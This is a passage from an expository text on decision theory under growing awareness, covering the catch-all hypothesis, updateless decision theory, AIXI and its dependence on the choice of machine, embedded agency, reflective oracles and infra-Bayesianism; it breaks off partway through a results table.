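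Even choosing which ratios to keep can be difficult, because the old ratios may conflict. Pettigrew discusses an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani in which you are staying with Bob, who rents his flat, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "the singer is a tenant" also gets 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the landlord must stay exactly as likely as Bob and exactly as likely as a tenant, then Bob is as likely as a tenant, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. You could instead give Bob and the landlord 0.4 each and the other tenant 0.2, but then the probability of a tenant rises to 0.6, so a tenant and the landlord are no longer equally likely. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes that we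 need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs to the new list.

### Pettigrew on when old beliefs still count

Pettigrew asks whether the usual arguments for conditionalising also establish how an agent should respond to awareness growth. They support three different norms. One kind of argument compares plans for updating by their expected utility. To calculate this, the agent needs to know what she would believe under each plan in each possible world, but the worlds she can describe do not specify which new ideas she will have. The argument therefore places no constraint on her.

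A second kind of argument uses bets to show that her present probabilities should be a weighted average of the ones she might adopt later. This requirement is very weak. Suppose she thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. She could plan to lower her probability for the left to 5/12 if she learns of a distinction within the left, and raise it to 7/12 if she learns of one within the right. She has no reason to make either change, but the plan meets the requirement because the two values average to 1/2. A third kind of argument uses her old probabilities to evaluate possible new ones. After a split, it implies that she should keep her old probabilities, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict. It doesn't apply after an expansion, because the old possibilities no longer cover everything.

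He concludes that old probabilities constrain an agent only while they keep their "normative authority" for her. They tend to lose it when she realises that she would have started with different ones had she known of the new possibility. She may then choose new starting probabilities over the longer list and update them on all her evidence. Usually only some of the old probabilities lose their authority. For example, learning that Jan might be a leftist can disturb the agent's beliefs about Jan's politics without affecting her beliefs about the number of white rhinos.

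An agent should not ignore a new possibility that she takes seriously. If she still gives a probability of 1/3 to each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, she will pay £1 for each of three bets that pay £3, one on each possibility. She breaks even if Jan is any of these, but loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. This risk of loss with no chance of gain is a reason to give the new possibility some probability, though it doesn't determine how much. Pettigrew also thinks that no norm determines when old beliefs should lose their authority, so two people with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same new idea without either being irrational.

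### "Something I have not thought of"

An agent can reserve some probability from the start for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", as Savage suggested to Barnard, but must still decide how much of it to give to a new possibility. The gardener could begin with 0.27 for rain, 0.63 for dry weather and 0.1 for anything else. When she hears of hail, she splits the 0.1 and leaves the other two probabilities alone. Hail could get 0.08 or 0.01, with the rest staying in reserve.

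To update on evidence before she has heard of hail, she also needs a likelihood for the catch-all. Suppose she finds her lettuces full of holes, and thinks this has a probability of 0.001 after either rain or dry weather. If the probability of holes given "something else" is 0.5, the probability of the catch-all rises from 0.1 to about 0.98. If the probability of holes given "something else" is 0.0001, the probability of the catch-all falls to about 0.01. The correct likelihood is an average over the hypotheses she has not thought of, weighted by their probabilities, so she cannot calculate it. For this reason, the philosopher Wesley Salmon called the probability of evidence given the catch-all utterly intractable.

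The philosopher Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. For example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry collections receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. He has good reason to think the book is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may expect that a theory nobody has formulated yet will replace the present ones. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess, and that standard Bayesianism requires the catch-all anyway, because an agent who considers "novel or poetry" must also consider its negation.

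Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent can have such a thought, but doubt that rationality requires it. They also question whether "everything else" is well defined for someone who has no access to the full set of possibilities. De Canson's examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability, but they help less with how probable a particular piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Knowing that your friend likes experimental books may make "something else" probable, but you can't work out from that how likely such a book is to weigh two kilos.

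The catch-all is easiest to use when the agent knows what kind of surprise to expect. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a person who samples objects one after another and has beliefs about whether the next will be new to her. A naturalist catching butterflies is in roughly this position, since she can estimate how often she will find a new species without being able to describe one.

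Choosing how to act also requires a utility for the unknown, which past surprises can help estimate. Suppose something unforeseen damaged the gardener's plants in two of the last twenty springs, with an average loss of 30 units. If the future resembles the past, she should expect to lose 3 units a year to such surprises. A tray of spare seedlings that costs 1 unit and would halve the damage saves 1.5 on average, so it is worth buying. The catch-all can thus justify spare capacity, savings or a preference for decisions she can undo, but not a specific precaution such as netting, which helps against hail but not against a late frost. The estimate also understates the loss if the next surprise is much worse than any earlier one.

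### Policies chosen in advance

In some decision theories, the agent chooses a complete policy before learning anything, much as in Savage's first proverb. One example is updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, which says an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain its appeal with a card game in *Embedded Agency*. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that gives him the best expected score if he is honest. Alice loses p² dollars.

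If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents because Bob will say 1/2. An agent who considers only the card in her hand therefore shows it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar when she draws a high card. This policy costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card. An agent who follows updateless decision theory hides the low card.

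Alice's policy does not depend on exact probabilities. If the chance of a high card is q, she loses q² by always hiding her card and q on average by showing low cards, so hiding is better for every q between 0 and 1. A missing possibility is a more serious problem. Suppose Alice draws a blank card. Her policy doesn't cover this case, and her earlier self had no view about what Bob would infer if she hid such a card. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. That is fine if her prior already contains every possibility, but a realistic agent has to be able to think of new ones.

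Alice cannot fill the gap by planning for each surprise because, as Pettigrew points out, she becomes aware of a possibility as soon as she considers it. She might have a disposition to react in some way to things she has never imagined, and he thinks we can understand updating plans as dispositions of this kind. But to choose the best disposition in advance, she would have to calculate how each one performs in situations she cannot describe. She could also ask what she would have committed to had she known about blank cards. That requires a probability for blank cards, which she never had and reverse Bayesianism does not supply. Finally, she could adopt a general rule that if anything unexpected happens, she will work out what to do then. She would then be deciding after seeing the card, which the theory was designed to avoid.

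## AIXI: an ideal agent that must be larger than its world

An agent that started with a complete list of possibilities would never have to cope with awareness growth. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent of this kind, AIXI, whose list contains every world that a computer program could simulate. He intended it as a standard for artificial general intelligence, against which people could compare the agents they build.

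### How AIXI predicts and chooses

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible before a final step, m. The definition takes the possible actions, observations and rewards as given.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each one reads AIXI's actions and prints the observations and rewards that follow, so it fully specifies how some world responds to the agent. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin once for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, in 1964. Programs can also use further coin tosses while they run, so the hypotheses include worlds that involve chance.

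To predict, AIXI discards the programs that contradict what has happened so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. A program that involves chance loses more weight the less probable the events were under it. Suppose only two programs are left, A with ten bits and B with twelve. A has four times the weight of B, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

AIXI chooses by looking ahead over every sequence of actions and responses. Suppose it can press a red or a green button at each step. Red gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. Green always gives 0 if A is right and 1 if B is right. With one step left, red is worth 0.5 and green only 0.2. With ten steps left, pressing red throughout is worth 5, but AIXI can also try green once and then stay with the better button. This earns 10 if B is right and 4.5 if A is right, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6. AIXI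 therefore tries green, and in this example it would do so whenever more than four steps remain. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the calculation already includes what it will learn.

Demski and Garrabrant give the general formula for the action at step k. In the version below, the round brackets after each "max" or "Σ" show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

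It is easiest to read from the right:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of the program q.
- The sum before it adds up the weights of all the programs that, run on the machine U with the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The result is the weight of one complete history.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the reward that AIXI would collect in that history from now on.
- The alternating "max" and "Σ" work backwards from the last step. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given what AIXI would know by then.
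- "arg max" selects the action that begins the best plan.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially as an agent looks further ahead. With two actions and four possible responses, ten steps already give over a billion. The sum over programs is even harder to compute, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can identify all of them. No computer can therefore run AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that no computation produces guesses that are sure to settle on AIXI's exact actions. For any margin, though, some computation settles on actions whose expected reward is within that margin of AIXI's, but nobody can tell when its guesses have settled. If this were the only difficulty, AIXI would be an extreme case of the cost claim, an ideal that agents approach as they get more computing power.

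### What the complete list guarantees

AIXI's predictions come with a strong guarantee. Let w be the prior weight of some hypothesis h. The probability that the weighted mixture gives to any sequence of events is a sum over all hypotheses, and one term of this sum is w times the probability that h gives to it. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w · h(events). Taking logarithms gives

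loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + log₂(1/w)

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, measured in bits. Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts the weather well. Its weight is 2^(−1,000), so AIXI's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long they both go on predicting. Over a million days that comes to a thousandth of a bit per day.

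This argument does not depend on h being true. Demski and Garrabrant therefore describe the hypotheses as experts, and the agent trusts an expert more when that expert predicts better than the agent does. They add that AIXI need not assume the world is computable, because in any world it predicts almost as well as any computable predictor.

No comparable bound covers AIXI's actions. Each observation tests the predictions of every program, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took, so one that always presses red gets no evidence about what pressing green would do. Demski and Garrabrant mention two results about actions, and both require realizability, the assumption that the true environment has some weight in the prior. The first is that AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, which almost restates AIXI's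 definition. The second, by Leike, concerns a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best possible.

Orseau (2010) had already proved, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, that AIXI itself has no such guarantee. Even Leike's result allows serious mistakes, because an agent that destroys something irreplaceable on its first day still meets the standard if it later does as well as any agent could in the situation it has created. To show that the reward lost to mistakes becomes negligible per step, Leike also had to assume that the agent can always recover from them.

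### A fair coin that is not on the list

A small example shows what can happen without realizability. An agent watches tosses of a fair coin but allows only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.7. It starts with equal confidence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and every tail divides them by the same number. If heads lead tails by d, then

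odds = (7/3)^d, so log-odds = d · ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85d

A lead of two heads, which can occur after two tosses, gives odds of 5.4 to 1, so the agent is already 84% confident in a false hypothesis. More tosses don't help, because the lead in a series of fair tosses keeps returning to zero and eventually passes any limit in either direction. The agent therefore becomes almost certain that the probability is 0.7, later almost certain that it is 0.3, and so on forever. After 100 tosses, there is about a 62% chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of the two.

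The guarantee for predictions still holds. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2, so the agent's total loss is never more than one bit above the better hypothesis's loss. But in the long run, the agent and both hypotheses each lose about 0.13 bits more per toss than someone who knows the coin is fair.

The agent's bad predictions also lead to bad actions. When heads lead by two, it puts the chance of another head at 0.64, so it will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads, though the ticket is worth only 0.50. A bookmaker can sell it heads tickets at that price whenever heads lead by at least two, and tails tickets whenever tails do. The bookmaker makes 0.10 per ticket on average, and the agent never learns to refuse.

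Adding "fair" to the agent's list of hypotheses solves the problem, even at a low weight, just as one chance in a thousand was enough for the cook to eventually blame the refrigerator. AIXI would not make this agent's mistake, because a program for a fair coin is short and so has a high weight. The coin is a problem for agents that can store only some of the possible hypotheses, which includes every physical agent. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed.

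### Choosing the machine

Even if the list includes every computable world, someone still has to choose the universal machine that runs the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This does little harm to prediction. If a 500-bit compiler translates programs from one machine to another, switching machines adds at most 500 bits to the bound on the loss.

For actions, the difference can be permanent. Suppose a different machine makes program B ten bits longer. The odds in favour of A rise from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1, and AIXI tries the green button only if more than 4,096 steps remain. With fewer steps, it presses red until the end. If B is right, AIXI never discovers this and loses half the reward it could have earned.

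*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe this problem can be. Rewards are scaled so that the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a world that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of worlds as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, all later rewards are zero. With the right choice of machine, this world gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2, where ε is a small number.

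While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobeying means zero reward forever, so the value of disobeying is less than 0.01. The agent will follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average reward of 1/3, when random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic.

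The agent with the coin failed because its list of hypotheses did not include the true one. Here AIXI gives positive weight to every computable world, including the true one, so realizability holds. It still fails because it never takes the action that would correct its beliefs.

The result also undermines the usual measure of AIXI's performance. Legg–Hutter intelligence, proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. AIXI gets the highest score by definition if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on another machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any other if the machine is chosen to suit it. They also considered Pareto optimality, a weaker standard that a policy meets if no other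 policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets it, because for each policy some computable environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes any alternative.

One remedy would be to require AIXI to use a natural machine rather than a contrived one like the dogmatic machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring short compilers to and from a reference machine leaves open which reference machine to choose. It also may not exclude much, since with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. A variant called BayesExp eventually does well on average whichever machine it uses, but it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward.

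Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. They did not show that AIXI would behave foolishly with an ordinary programming language, and it may well not. But the theory does not determine the weights on which AIXI's behaviour depends, just as reverse Bayesianism did not determine the gardener's probability for hail. AIXI is still used as a benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound on intelligence, while noting that it is optimal only on average under its prior and that neither AIXI nor the measure of intelligence is computable. That upper bound is correct relative to the machine chosen to define the measure.

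### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. They imagine Alexei playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is in the same position. No program can compute AIXI, and every world on its list is computable, so none of those worlds contains AIXI.

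Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than her world and made of the same kind of stuff, so events can damage or alter her, and she can alter herself. She has no clear boundary where actions go out and observations come in. *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include her, and therefore the model itself.

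Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy needs more than an approximation of AIXI that takes less computation. They accept that an ideal nobody can run can still explain how real agents work, but they object that AIXI succeeds by updating over a list that contains the true world, from a position outside that world. An embedded agent has to solve problems that don't arise for this method, which they call "different in kind".

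Suppose Emmy wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at her map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong. A faster computer would let her draw a more detailed map, but that map would be false too, because the road would still depend on what she drew.

Choosing between actions can also go wrong. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The second half of P would then be true, because logicians count an "if" statement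 as true when its condition is false. So if P is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent would have taken the $10 if it had too little time to find the proof, so more computing power makes it do worse. This is strong evidence that not all of Emmy's difficulties come from a lack of computing power. It is less clear how widely the problem applies. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this program is lopsided, since it takes the $10 only by default, and that in a more symmetrical version the choice depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs.

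They also concede that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, because a short description can generate a very large world. The true hypothesis would then be on the agent's list, but the agent could work out only a few of its consequences. It still couldn't update by Bayes' rule, which requires knowing how probable each hypothesis makes each observation. Logical induction is an attempt to describe good reasoning for an agent in this position.

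### Putting the agent on its own list

The most direct formal reply is to treat the agent's own actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a version called Joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and responses. In about the simplest environment possible, which repeats the agent's last action back to it, ordinary AIXI learns the rule. But for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's predictions never become reliably accurate, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct responses falls to zero. Realizability fails because no program on its list generates those actions.

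The result concerns the worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. The universal prior also assigns some probability to sequences that stop. When they rescaled Joint AIXI's predictions to remove this probability, it could again learn any deterministic environment in which the interaction never ends.

A list that contains the agent is even harder to construct when several agents reason about one another. If two players each predict the other by simulating him, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither finishes. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to the other's actual strategy. But it is hard to find a list of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which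 strategy on the list the other player is using. Adding a missing strategy doesn't solve this, because the player whose list has grown may now prefer a different strategy, which is missing from the other player's list.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this circularity. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer will be wrong. A reflective oracle instead says "yes" half of the time, so the program prints 1 exactly half of the time, without contradiction. The same idea explains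 why good players of rock-paper-scissors choose at random.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses such oracles to define a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as the one doing the reasoning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) finds that the earlier work had not fully solved the problem Kalai and Lehrer posed, and gives a solution. Its class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such a prior approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game also approach one if they use Thompson sampling.

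This shows that self-reference alone doesn't make a complete list impossible. The solution is entirely formal, and a computer can approximate the oracle but can't determine how close the approximation is. However, all the players must share the same oracle, and each has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. Reflective oracles let Emmy reason about agents like herself, but they don't make her list any smaller. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would handle self-improvement.

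Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, ask how an agent should act once it is on its own list. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. What an agent learns about itself can therefore be evidence about others. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. If p is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, then

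EU(cooperate) = 3p

EU(defect) = 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

An agent that treats its own choice as evidence cooperates if p is above 5/7. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior supports treating one's own choice as evidence. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, because the same code can describe both, so the prior gives it more weight.

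They also show that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs about the universe. This result assumes a grain of truth. To satisfy that assumption, they construct a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and prove that it exists. Its list of possible universes includes every computable one. Like the work on reflective oracles, this construction removes the separation between agent and world by idealising the agent further. It also leaves open whether evidence about a copy is the right basis for a choice, which decision theorists still dispute.

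### An agent with limited room

In research on continual learning, in which a system never stops adapting, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to store the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. Earlier studies imposed this limit by hand, for example by restricting the agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent's being embedded in its environment.

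Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells, is one world that fits the definition. Each cell changes according to its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, and patterns of cells can carry out any computation. An agent in this world is a pattern in a finite region, with a boundary through which it receives inputs and sends outputs. Because it has finitely many cells, it cannot produce every sequence of inputs and outputs. A larger agent can produce more of them, but still not all.

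Lewandowski and colleagues do not ask the agent to find the true description of its world. They propose a different goal, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

An agent's score is K(future) − K(future | past), where K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces them when given its past inputs and outputs. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because its future is simple with or without its past. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score well, an agent must behave in a way that is complex but predictable from experience. The highest score an agent can reach provably depends on its capacity.

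K can't be computed in general, so for experiments they replaced it with prediction errors. The score becomes the errors of a predictor that has stopped learning minus those of one that continues to learn. They prove that an agent seeking this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. They then trained neural networks to maximise the score, with the agent observing only its own actions. Deep linear networks kept up a high score and did better with more layers. Networks with a standard nonlinear element, which are much closer to those in ordinary use, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

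Of the formal replies, this one takes the most account of Emmy's size, since it never assumes that the true world is on her list. But the conclusion that she should keep learning follows partly from how the goal is defined. If the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same and the score is zero. Interactivity also doesn't help Emmy make particular decisions, such as whether to protect her seedlings from hail. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that a system able to sustain high interactivity can also learn behaviour that earns rewards. Their experiment did not test this, because it had no outside world to provide rewards.

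## Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction: two formal repairs

Savage's agent and AIXI both attach a single probability to each possibility they consider. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people do not behave as if they had such probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball after choosing a bet:

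| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet B | nothing | win $100 | nothing |
| Bet C | win $100 | nothing | win $100 |
| Bet D | nothing | win $100 | win $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they are maximising expected utility, the first preference means p(red) is greater than p(black). The second means p(black) + p(yellow) is greater than p(red) + p(yellow), so p(black) is greater than p(red). No single probability for black is consistent with both preferences.

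The choices make sense if people use many probabilities at once. They know that p(red) is 1/3, and they allow p(black) to be anything from 0 to 2/3. Suppose they score each bet by its lowest chance of winning over this range. Bet A scores 1/3, and bet B scores 0 because there may be no black balls. Bet C scores 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls, and bet D scores 2/3. If they choose the bet with the best worst case (the maximin rule), they therefore choose A over B and D over C.

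Philosophers call such a range a credal set if it includes its own end points and every mixture of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that natural axioms about preferences imply the maximin rule for these sets, much as Savage's axioms imply expected utility. But the person at the urn knows the colours, the bets and the prizes, and is missing only a probability.

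### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel apply credal sets to a harder problem, in which the agent's hypotheses do not include the true world. They presented their theory, infra-Bayesianism, in the 2020 post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote up under the name Diffractor. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

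For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every second bit is a 0. Suppose an agent can either pass or bet on each bit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that bets on 0 at every second bit and passes on the others is sure to win 50 in 100 rounds. It doesn't need a theory of the other bits, which could come from a process that no computer can simulate.

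Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define this for an agent that acts repeatedly. In each round the agent takes an action a, makes an observation o and receives a reward r(a, o). A hypothesis M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. The value of an action is its expected reward in the worst case:

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)]

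An environment is consistent with M if its behaviour always stays within these sets. It may change from round to round and react to what the agent has done. Over T rounds, the agent's regret is

regret = T · max f(a) − expected total reward

in whichever consistent environment makes this largest. The agent thus compares itself with someone who knew from the start that M was true, but did not know how the world would behave within the limits M sets. Low regret on every hypothesis in the list means that the agent does nearly as well as that person whichever hypothesis is true.

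This helps the agent that allowed a fair coin only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 or 0.7, and so paid a bookmaker 0.60 for tickets worth 0.50. If it had instead held the single hypothesis that the probability on each toss lies between 0.3 and 0.7, it would have been right about the fair coin. In the worst case a ticket is worth only 0.30, so the agent would refuse to pay 0.60. It would also refuse to pay 0.35, even though the ticket is actually worth 0.50.

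Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example with a cleverer opponent. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. Bob gains $1.10 if he answers correctly, loses $1 if he doesn't, and may refuse to answer. He is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the facts. Whichever question he hears, one of the two answers must then have a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by giving it. But Omega can predict his answers, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average:

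0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

Infra-Bayesian Ingrid makes no assumption about how Omega chooses the question. Whatever she plans to answer, her credal set includes an Omega that picks the question against her, so she refuses. Bob was harmed by a missing hypothesis, as in the example of the cook and the refrigerator. He could also have avoided harm by including the hypothesis that Omega predicts him, but Ingrid needs no theory of Omega. She would do better with a coin that Omega could not predict, because random answers are right half of the time and earn an average of 5 cents a round. Diffractor deliberately leaves this option out, since an agent that is part of its world may have no source of random numbers that the rest of the world cannot read.

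### Updating on a coin toss

An agent with a credal set also has to learn from what it observes, and updating each member of the set by Bayes' rule does not work well. Diffractor shows why with a game. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In COPY it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, two plans compare like this:

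| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. If the coin then shows heads, an agent that updates the two environments separately still considers both possible, because heads was equally likely in both. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The two answers look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

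The infra-Bayesian update keeps two more numbers for each environment. One, λ, is the probability that the environment gave to what happened, here 0.5 for both. The other, b, is the expected reward from what could have happened but did not. Had the coin shown tails, the agent would have said "tails", so b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent then values each answer as

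λ · (expected reward now) + b

Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan. A final step rescales the numbers so that a reward certain to be 1 is still worth 1. If there is only one environment, b is the same for every answer and cannot affect the choice, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

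The number b depends on the rewards, so how the agent updates on an observation depends partly on what it wants. In Savage's theory, beliefs are separate from desires, so two people with the same prior who see the same coin flip end up with the same probabilities.

Because the agent keeps to plans made in advance, Kosoy and Appel can also represent worlds that respond to the agent's plan, as in updateless decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box. Suppose the open box holds 1, and the closed box holds 10 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Kosoy and Appel list one world for each possible prediction, and add an artificial rule that gives the agent an unlimited reward if it acts contrary to the prediction in that world. The worst case is then always a world in which the prediction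 is correct. Taking only the closed box has a worst case of 10, and taking both has a worst case of 1, so the agent takes only the closed box.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on this problem with imperfect predictors. It took one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy for these payoffs. They had given the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

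### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent loses by choosing for the worst case. Their agents chose repeatedly between two levers, one of which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and assumed the worse of the two worlds.

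| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
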